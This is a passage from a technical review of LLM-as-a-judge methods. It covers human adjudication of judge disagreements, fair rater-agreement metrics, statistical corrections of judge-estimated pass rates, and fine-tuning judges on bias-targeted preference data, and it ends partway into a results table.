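The evaluator also has to decide who settles disagreements between reviewers. Li and colleagues had planned for a second person to label every item but used an LLM, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. An author then decided the 39 items on which the LLM and the reviewer differed. A person chose every final label, but nobody rechecked items on which the reviewer and the LLM made the same mistake. The LLM was a poor substitute on everyday preferences, where it differed from the reviewer on 21 of 50 items. It differed on only 3 of 42 items that asked whether evidence supported an answer.

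### What people decide when judges disagree

The same study shows how useful human review can be for choosing between two judges. The table covers the items where exactly one judge agreed with the benchmark's label.

| Benchmark | Disputed items | Reviewer sided with GPT-6 | Reviewer sided with Jev | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| RewardBench | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
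| HaluEval | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

On JudgeBench's difficult problems, the reviewer almost always sided with GPT-6, with splits of 27 to 0 on reasoning and 9 to 0 on coding. This supports sending similar disputes to the stronger judge first.

The review also found errors in benchmark labels. On HaluEval, which tests whether evidence supports an answer, both judges disagreed with the original label on 26 of the 240 answers in the study, and the final human label matched the judges' on 24 of those. With the corrected labels, Jev went from 0.8 points ahead of GPT-6 to 2.5 points behind. Apart from the 20 controls, Li and colleagues didn't review items where both judges agreed with the original label, so some label errors may remain.

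The disputes Pall reviewed were much more evenly balanced. Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4-mini, a far smaller model, had both judged answers about financial regulation that an automatic text match had rejected. Pall reviewed the 174 answers on which they disagreed and sided with Gemini on 56.9% and with phi4-mini on 43.1%. Two other people reviewed 62 of these disputes and also found a nearly even split, so the result doesn't depend on one person's standards. Human review had much more to contribute here, because always accepting Gemini's verdict would have decided 43% of the disputes wrongly.

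Pall also checked 64 items on which the two judges agreed, and rejected their shared verdict on 11% of them.

Some apparent disputes between LLM judges and human graders come from the scoring scale. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared a panel of three LLM judges with expert graders, counting a score of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a pass. The panel passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed. The experts had given 32 of those a 4 or 5, but the judges' instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 and 7, so a judge had to give a mostly correct proof either a passing score or a score no higher than 1. An evaluator should look for such mismatches before paying people to settle disputes.

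Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier scores. Its grades agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the judges on 18, but 40 proofs are too few for this split to show a real preference for either side. The disputes were often about a technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The evaluator can settle such questions once, in the grading rules, instead of leaving each reviewer to decide them.

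### Reviewers have biases too

Human reviewers may favour the same irrelevant features as LLM judges. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* raised this objection in 2024, with examples including authority and appearance. If reviewers also trust invented citations, their labels will confirm the judge's bias.

Feng and colleagues go further and argue that human judgments are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard, but their figures don't quite support this. People gave conflicting verdicts on 33.2% of close pairs, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model tested. But Gemini's rate measures how often it contradicted itself when the order was switched, while the human rate measures how often two different people disagreed. The human rate therefore mixes order effects with ordinary differences of opinion. Even so, GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on 43.6% of close pairs, more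 often than the two people contradicted each other.

Inconsistency is also easier to fix than a shared bias, because it averages out with more reviewers. To find a shared bias, the evaluator can run a small version of the bias audit on people. One group sees a pair with headings or citations added to the worse answer, and another sees the same pair without them. If the first group picks the worse answer more often, the reviewers have the bias too. The evaluator should then remove the formatting or have reviewers check the citations before they choose.

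Human reviewers can be useful even if they are biased, as long as their biases differ from the judge's. Their biases may differ on formatting, since Soumik's annotators preferred markdown much less strongly than most of the judges did.

### Evaluating judges where people disagree

Researchers often measure how well an LLM judge agrees with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings, and compare that with how well people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because pooling averages out individual errors, so the judge is compared with a less noisy label than each person is.

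In the earlier example, two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority of three such reviewers on 74%, so it looks better than a single reviewer even though it is equally accurate.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person's ratings with the median of the others'. The paper reanalyses three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (notes that accompany a change to a program) explained the reason for the change. The table shows some of the results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

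| Items | Judge with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, contested | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability, all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Java code summaries, contested | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

GPT-4 appears to beat people as a judge of code readability and of the full set of commit messages. In a fair comparison it falls behind on both, though the readability difference is not statistically significant. On the contested commit messages, where the ratings differed by at least two points, its lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, which is not significant. When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead of a pooled label, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

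On the contested code summaries, the lead doesn't shrink at all. Each summary has only three raters, so holding one out leaves two, and their median averages out very little. He and colleagues therefore recommend at least four raters per item.

The remaining lead seems to come from how He and colleagues selected the summaries. They counted a summary as contested when its raters disagreed, so those raters were bound to show low agreement with each other. A rater who played no part in the selection doesn't have this disadvantage. To test this, they put a human rater in the judge's place and selected summaries by the other two raters' disagreement. That person beat the other two by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Its lead on contested items is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

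Selecting only unanimous items distorts the result in the other direction, because human agreement on them is perfect by definition and any judge looks worse by comparison. When the held-out person's rating no longer affected which commit messages counted as unanimous, human agreement on the reason for the change dropped from 1.00 to 0.76. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the original judges. On the contested commit messages, they scored between 0.50 and 0.56, slightly below the held-out person's 0.57.

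For evaluators who need one number, He and colleagues propose human-ceiling agreement (HCA), which gives contested items less weight. For item *i*, let *C*ᵢ be the average distance between two people's ratings, *D*ᵢ the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and *R*ᵢ the distance expected from a random scorer that uses each rating as often as people do. Then:

$$w_i = \max(0, R_i - C_i), \qquad \text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - C_i)}$$

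A judge scores 0 if it does no better than the random scorer and 1 if it is as close to people as they are to each other. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5 and people use each equally often. An item that three people rate 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, while an item they rate 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0 because those ratings are further apart than random ratings would be. On the reasons in commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.75.

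HCA works for choosing between judges, but it gives little information about contested items, which made up half of the commit messages but only 17% of the weight. He and colleagues recommend reporting results on those items separately and keeping human review for them. They also ask researchers to publish every rater's scores, because a pooled label hides which items people disagreed about.

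## Using human labels to correct the judge's overall scores

Human review corrects individual verdicts, but evaluators usually want an overall result, such as a ranking of answers or the share that are acceptable. A few hundred human labels can correct that result even when most of the judge's verdicts stay unchanged. The judge's own comparisons don't contain the information needed to estimate its bias, although some methods try to use them in place of human labels.

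### Why comparisons alone can't reveal a length bias

Evaluators often turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a quality score and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. Evaluators can account for length bias by adding a term for length.

Let θ be an answer's quality, and let *x* be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Let *c* be the judge's preference for length and κ its preference for the answer shown first. The chance that the judge prefers A, shown first, to B is:

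$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + c(x_A - x_B) + \kappa\big)$$

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. It seems that an evaluator could fit this model to enough verdicts and read off *c*, but Xu and colleagues showed in July 2026 that this is impossible. The formula depends on each answer only through the sum θ + *cx*. Pick any number δ, add δ*x* to each answer's quality and subtract δ from *c*, and the sum becomes:

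$$(\theta + \delta x) + (c - \delta)x$$
$$= \theta + cx$$

The δ terms cancel, so every predicted verdict stays the same. Suppose that, averaged over both orders, a judge picks a long answer over a short one 62% of the time, a log-odds of 0.5. This could happen if the judge had no length bias and the long answer were better by 0.5, or if the judge had a length preference of 1 and the long answer were worse by 0.5.

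Swapping the answers separates position bias from quality, as described earlier, but an answer's length is the same in every comparison.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues set *c* to different values, refitted the quality scores each time, and measured how much worse the model fit the verdicts. In 48 sets of answers judged by four open models, the fit never got worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

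Fitting software still returns a value for *c*, because it usually adds a prior, a mild assumption that quality scores and biases are close to zero. If φ is an answer's apparent quality (θ + *cx*), *N* is the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² are the strengths of the priors on quality and on bias, the estimate is:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\text{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\,\text{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

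The covariance in the numerator measures how much apparent quality rises with length. The formula counts nearly all of that rise as bias, which is right only if long answers are no better than short ones.

### When the correction helps and when it hurts

The table shows how many of the best items each ranking found, with and without the length correction. The first six rows come from the sets of 30 answers in which Xu and colleagues added empty phrases regardless of quality.

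| Judge or data set | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | 58% | 52% |

The correction improved five cheap judges by 20 to 32 percentage points. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the other three judges had just three to five sets each. Most frontier judges already found all the best answers, so the correction could not help them. It slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which tends to score shorter answers higher. A simpler method, removing the part of each score that length predicts, did as well as the full model on the five cheap judges (85% for both).

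On SummEval, people had given longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed a real sign of quality. The loss on Nectar is weaker evidence of harm, since GPT-4 produced the reference rankings and may itself favor detailed responses.

In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and it began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. An evaluator can't check this correlation without an independent measure of quality.

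### Trusted labels and paired versions

One remedy is to collect trusted labels on a few pairs, from people or a much stronger judge, and use the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores. For each number of labels, Xu and colleagues simulated 6,000 such decisions on 60 sets of answers. With five labels, two decisions wrongly accepted the correction. With ten or more, none did, although 60 sets are too few to rule out mistakes on up to 6% of sets.

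The test can reject a correction that would have helped. With 40 labels, it allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality, so the rankings found 76% of the best answers on average. Always applying the correction would have raised this to 85%.

Human labels can also set the size of the correction. On LLMBar, Xu and colleagues used human preferences to learn how much weight to give GPT-4o-mini's verdicts after accounting for length and formatting. Agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one misleading subset and from 63% to 80% on another. On ordinary pairs, it barely changed (94% to 93%).

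The other remedy needs no human labels of quality. The evaluator writes the same content in a short and a long version and has the judge compare them. Both versions have the same θ, so it drops out of the formula:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing the long version} = c \pm \kappa$$

The sign is plus when the long version comes first and minus when it comes second. Suppose the judge picks the long version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so *c* is their average, 0.90. The evaluator can then subtract 0.90 from the apparent quality of each long answer.

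To test this design, Xu and colleagues moved *c* by up to one unit from its best value and measured the drop in log-likelihood. A larger drop means the verdicts give stronger evidence for the best value over the others. The drop was 10.8 with 8 pieces of content in two versions each, and 172.7 with 40 pieces. It was zero when they analysed the same verdicts without including which versions belonged together.

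Paired versions also have limits. If a judge picks the long version every time, as GPT-4o-mini did with elaborated answers, these pairs show only that the bias is large. To find out how much quality the bias outweighs, the evaluator also needs comparisons between long and short answers with different content. The result applies only to the kind of length tested. GPT-4o-mini penalized obvious filler, so a correction based on elaborate phrasing would be wrong for padded answers. People also have to check that the long version is no better than the short one, as in a bias audit.

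### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge passes or fails single answers, human labels allow a more direct correction. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The observed pass rate combines correctly passed good answers with wrongly passed bad ones:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate})(1 - \text{specificity})$$

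Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge passes 75% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the corrected rate is (0.75 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.35/0.55, or about 64%. At that rate, about 636 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes about 604 of those and 146 of the 364 bad ones, which makes 750, matching the observed 75%.

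Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on how good the model is. This judge overrates any model whose true rate is below 89% and underrates any model above that. It also shrinks a true difference of 10 points between models to 5.5. The same formula works for win rates, with the human preference as the true label.

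### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and the uncertainty in both carries over to the result. Let *p* be the observed rate over *n* answers, θ the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. With human labels on *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad answers, the variance is approximately:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

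More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. The denominator is smaller for a weaker judge, which widens the margin of error. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.2, the margin is five times what the numerator alone would give.

Suppose the judge in the example has evaluated 10,000 answers, and people have labelled a random 200 of them. The table gives the expected estimates and 95% margins of error. The last row uses a method explained below.

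| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 64% | ±6.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 64% | ±8.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 64% | ±5.3 points |

The judge alone looks very precise but is wrong by 11 points. The correction removes that error, but here it is less precise than ignoring the judge and using the 200 labels directly. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the finding that about 64% of a random sample was good.

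Changing which answers people label helps only a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, then labeling more of whichever kind of answer, good or bad, contributes more uncertainty. The best possible split between good and bad answers would reduce the margin in this example from 8.8 to 8.1 points. People would have to label extra answers to get that split, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are good.

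Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction beats using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the true rate must be close enough to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, qualified, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

On Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits. But they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

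### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the version known as PPI++ as:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

The first term is the share of labelled answers that people accepted. The term in brackets is the difference between the judge's pass rate on the whole set and its pass rate on the labelled answers. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and it is about 0.67 in the example.

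Suppose people accepted 65% of the 200 labelled answers and the judge passed 77% of them. The judge passed 75% of the whole set, so the sample was probably a little better than average. The corrected estimate is 0.65 + 0.67 × (0.75 − 0.77), or 63.7%.

If the judge's verdicts are useless, λ is close to zero and the method falls back on the human labels. It therefore shouldn't do worse than using those labels alone, unless a small sample gives a poor estimate of λ. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

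The older Rogan-Gladen formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the set being scored. For example, if an evaluator takes labels from a set where 40% of the answers were good and reuses them on a new set where 60% are, prediction-powered inference gives a biased result. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula stays correct as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the evaluator instead labels a random sample of the new answers, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

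When labels are very scarce, a small bias may be worth accepting if it reduces random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range derived from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

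### When the judge's errors depend on the model

A biased judge makes different errors on different models, because models differ in the features that sway it. Sensitivity and specificity measured once therefore can't reliably be reused for every model.

Suppose two models each answer 64% of questions correctly. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for one model and 0.40 for the other, because the second model's elaborate writing leads the judge to pass more wrong answers. The observed pass rates are 68% and 82%. If the evaluator corrects both with the average specificity of 0.60, the rates become 51% and 77%, so the correction widens the gap from 14 to 26 percentage points even though the models are equally accurate.

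Fiedler found a real case of this. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
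| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval made that result look certain. Only PPI++ put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overstated the lead.

The warning sign was the judge's Youden's J, which is its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, both with confidence intervals.

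Sharing a correction between models can mislead even when the difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Evaluators comparing models should therefore collect human labels on each model's answers.

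### Why labels from ambiguous cases give the wrong correction

An evaluator who already sends ambiguous cases to people has human labels, but only for the items that are hardest for the judge. The judge's error rates on those items don't apply to the rest. In the following example, the judge has low confidence on 200 of 1,000 answers.

| Items | Good, passed | Good, failed | Bad, passed | Bad, failed |
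|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure (200) | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Judge confident (800) | 533 | 7 | 94 | 166 |
| All (1,000) | 608 | 32 | 144 | 216 |

The true pass rate is 64%, but the judge passes 75.2% of items. If people label only the 200 unsure items, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 0.75 and its specificity 0.50. The formula then gives an estimated pass rate of 0.252/0.25, or 101%, which is impossible.

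Replacing the judge's verdicts on those 200 items with the human labels doesn't solve the problem either. The pass rate falls only from 75.2% to 72.7%, because the judge was confident about 94 of the 144 answers it wrongly passed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined the statistical conclusions researchers would draw from LLM labels in 37 annotation tasks. Simply mixing in some human labels left false-positive rates of 30% to 38%, instead of the intended 5%. Statistical corrections lowered the rate but made the tests miss more real effects. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions.

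Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives an example in which 2,688 patients took a heart test, but only 471 had the invasive procedure that shows whether they were ill. Of those 471, only 44 had tested negative. Counting only verified patients gives the test a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.144, because almost all the healthy people who had tested negative are missing.

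One way to fix this is to sample at random within each level of confidence and weight each group's result by its share of all items. In the example, people would accept about 50% of a random sample of the unsure items and 67.5% of a sample of the confident ones. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 64%, which is the true rate. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, since they only sort the items into groups.

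*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. It was 4.6 points when every group received the same number, because this put too many labels in tiny groups. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only slightly.

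The second repair lets people review ambiguous items more often, provided that the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. Each label is then weighted by the inverse of that chance. If people review all 200 unsure items and a random 80 of the 800 confident ones, each of the 80 counts ten times. The weighted counts give a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 on average. The random audits and reviews of critical cases described earlier can supply these labels if the evaluator records how each item was chosen.

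*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends the same weighting for error rates when a judge screens online content. Error rates measured on a validation set chosen for convenience can be wrong if risky or widely seen posts are harder to judge. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. If 1% of posts break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the others, most of the posts it flags are not violations.

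Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected for human review. If people reviewed only the 200 unsure items in a set of 1,000 and accepted half of them, the labels alone would be consistent with any true acceptance rate from 10% to 90% for the full set.

Very small selection probabilities are also a problem, because a few labels then carry very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that favouring uncertain items can make estimates less precise than uniform sampling when some selection probabilities are extreme. Setting a minimum selection probability for every item limits this loss of precision. A result in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) implies that if every item keeps at least half its selection probability under uniform sampling, the variance at most roughly doubles, however misleading the model's predictions are.

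### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, none of these corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Compared with using the labels alone, the best unbiased method multiplies their value by at most:

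$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

In the running example, ρ² is 0.37, so 200 labels are worth at most about 320. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the labels are worth at most twice their number.

A strong model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A judge that passes every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that passes 95% of right answers and rejects 45% of wrong ones has the same agreement, but it multiplies the value of the human labels by 1.2. The best possible judge at this level of agreement rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, which raises the factor to 1.8.

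The proof assumes that the estimate is unbiased, that people label a uniform random sample, and that the judge gives only pass or fail verdicts. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference. The proof also compares the judge's accuracy with the model's, which makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make the labels as useful as up to four times as many.

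On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for all six models. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but it still exceeded 2 only for weaker models.

Later work avoids some of the assumptions but hasn't shown much larger savings. Shen and colleagues allow the estimate to be biased, and their largest improvement, a 30% lower mean squared error, is equivalent to about 1.4 times as many labels. The proof also doesn't cover sampling separately by difficulty or confidence, but in Dorner and colleagues' own tests this was rarely equivalent to more than twice as many labels for frontier models.

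Choi and colleagues measured how many human labels the sensitivity and specificity correction saves with newer models. Eight models judged each other's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The best factor was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5, yet its factor was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

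These figures assume an ideal choice of labels and an unlimited number of free verdicts, so real savings from this correction would be even smaller. But prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same labels, so the figures don't show that the judges were useless.

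## Fine-tuning a judge on data that targets its biases

Fine-tuning is meant to remove the bias from a judge's verdicts, whereas correcting its scores leaves the judge unchanged. Most of the training data are pairs in which the worse answer has an attractive but irrelevant feature, so a judge that prefers the answer with that feature gets the pair wrong.

### OffsetBias, an early dataset

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a named bias, but they struggled to get answers of the right difficulty. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, and they did this in two ways.

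In the off-topic method, GPT-4 writes an instruction similar to the original but calling for a different answer, then answers the new instruction. The good answer to the original instruction comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. GPT-4's answer tends to be more detailed, but it answers the wrong question. In the erroneous method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original instruction with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. One example is a fluent description of the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea.

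Park and colleagues then discarded pairs as too easy if both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a judge trained on ordinary data got them right. This and other checks removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504, which they added to 268,000 ordinary preference examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with and without the new pairs and tested both versions on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 handmade pairs that the judge sees in both orders. The table gives the number of correct verdicts.

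| What makes the worse answer attractive | Verdicts | Untrained | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 | 8 | 26 | 29 |
| Concrete details | 28 | 15 | 26 | 28 |
| Invented content for a missing text | 26 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Continuing the user's text | 24 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| Answering a question inside the text | 24 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Familiar knowledge | 24 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
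| All | 160 | 82 (51.2%) | 106 (66.3%) | 136 (85.0%) |

Half of the 30 extra correct verdicts came from the third row. In these pairs, the user asks for a summary, for example, but forgets to include the text, and the worse answer summarizes a text that doesn't exist. Ordinary training had made the judge worse at spotting this. Ordinary training had already fixed most of the length problem, and OffsetBias added only three correct verdicts there. Zhou and colleagues also classify failures on familiar knowledge as judgment errors, so not all of the improvement is a reduction in bias.

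The OffsetBias data didn't help every judge equally. A reward model trained with it improved from 71.3% to 77.5% overall, but its accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 92% to 58%.

### Building pairs around named biases

Zhou and colleagues returned to the idea of naming the bias, with GPT-4o as the writer. Their bias-aware training data take three steps to build:

1. Take a question with a better and a worse answer from GRAM-fine-tuning-65K, a public set of preferences.
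2. Choose a bias at random and have GPT-4o write another wrong answer that looks plausible, contains subtle errors and displays the feature prominently. The better answer stays as it was. For biases that come from the prompt, such as position and bandwagon, change the prompt in the same way as JudgeBiasBench does.
3. Have GPT-4o compare the pair again, and discard it if the better answer no longer wins.

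For example, one user asks, "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice. The new wrong answer, written to sound assertive, gives the sum as "undoubtedly" 666.

The last step removed 11.9% of the generated items. GPT-4o was checking its own work, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with a model from another family, Qwen3-235B, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of items. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the two models would have agreed on 79% if each had discarded 11.9% of the items at random.

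A check of 100 retained items by two doctoral students is more reassuring. They found the right quality ranking in 96 and the intended feature in 87. GPT-4o failed most often with concreteness, which it added successfully in only 10 of 14 items.

### How the judge learns from the pairs

Generative judges go through two stages. The first, called a cold start, is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces that GPT-4o wrote for 100 examples of each bias. The choice of teacher affects the result, as the next section explains. If *x* is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens (short pieces of text) in the teacher's judgment, training minimizes:

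$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This makes each token of the teacher's judgment more probable, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the verdict.

The second stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, four in this case, and a simple rule scores each one:

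$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict} = \text{label}] - 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{wrong format}]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ to get what researchers call the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

If three of the four judgments are correct and all have the correct format, each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Difficult pairs that the judge sometimes gets right are therefore the most useful.

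Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With $w_i$ as the probability of judgment *i* under the updated judge divided by its probability under the judge that wrote it, GRPO maximizes:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *G* is the number of judgments in the group. The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a factor of about 1 ± ε in one update, and the last term penalizes the judge for moving too far from its starting point. The rule scores only the verdict and the format, so the judge can learn its own way of reasoning.

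Discriminative judges write no reasoning, so they need a different objective. Let $s^+$ be the score of the better answer, $s^-$ that of the original worse answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ those of the added wrong answers. The contrastive loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is 0.5. Suppose the better answer scores 2, the original worse answer 1, and a well-formatted wrong answer 2.5. The fraction is then 0.26 and the loss is 1.35. If training lowers the score of the well-formatted wrong answer to 1, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

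### How much the bias fell

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a generative judge in several ways. RewardBench and JudgeBench measure general judging ability. On both benchmarks, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders of the pair.

| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
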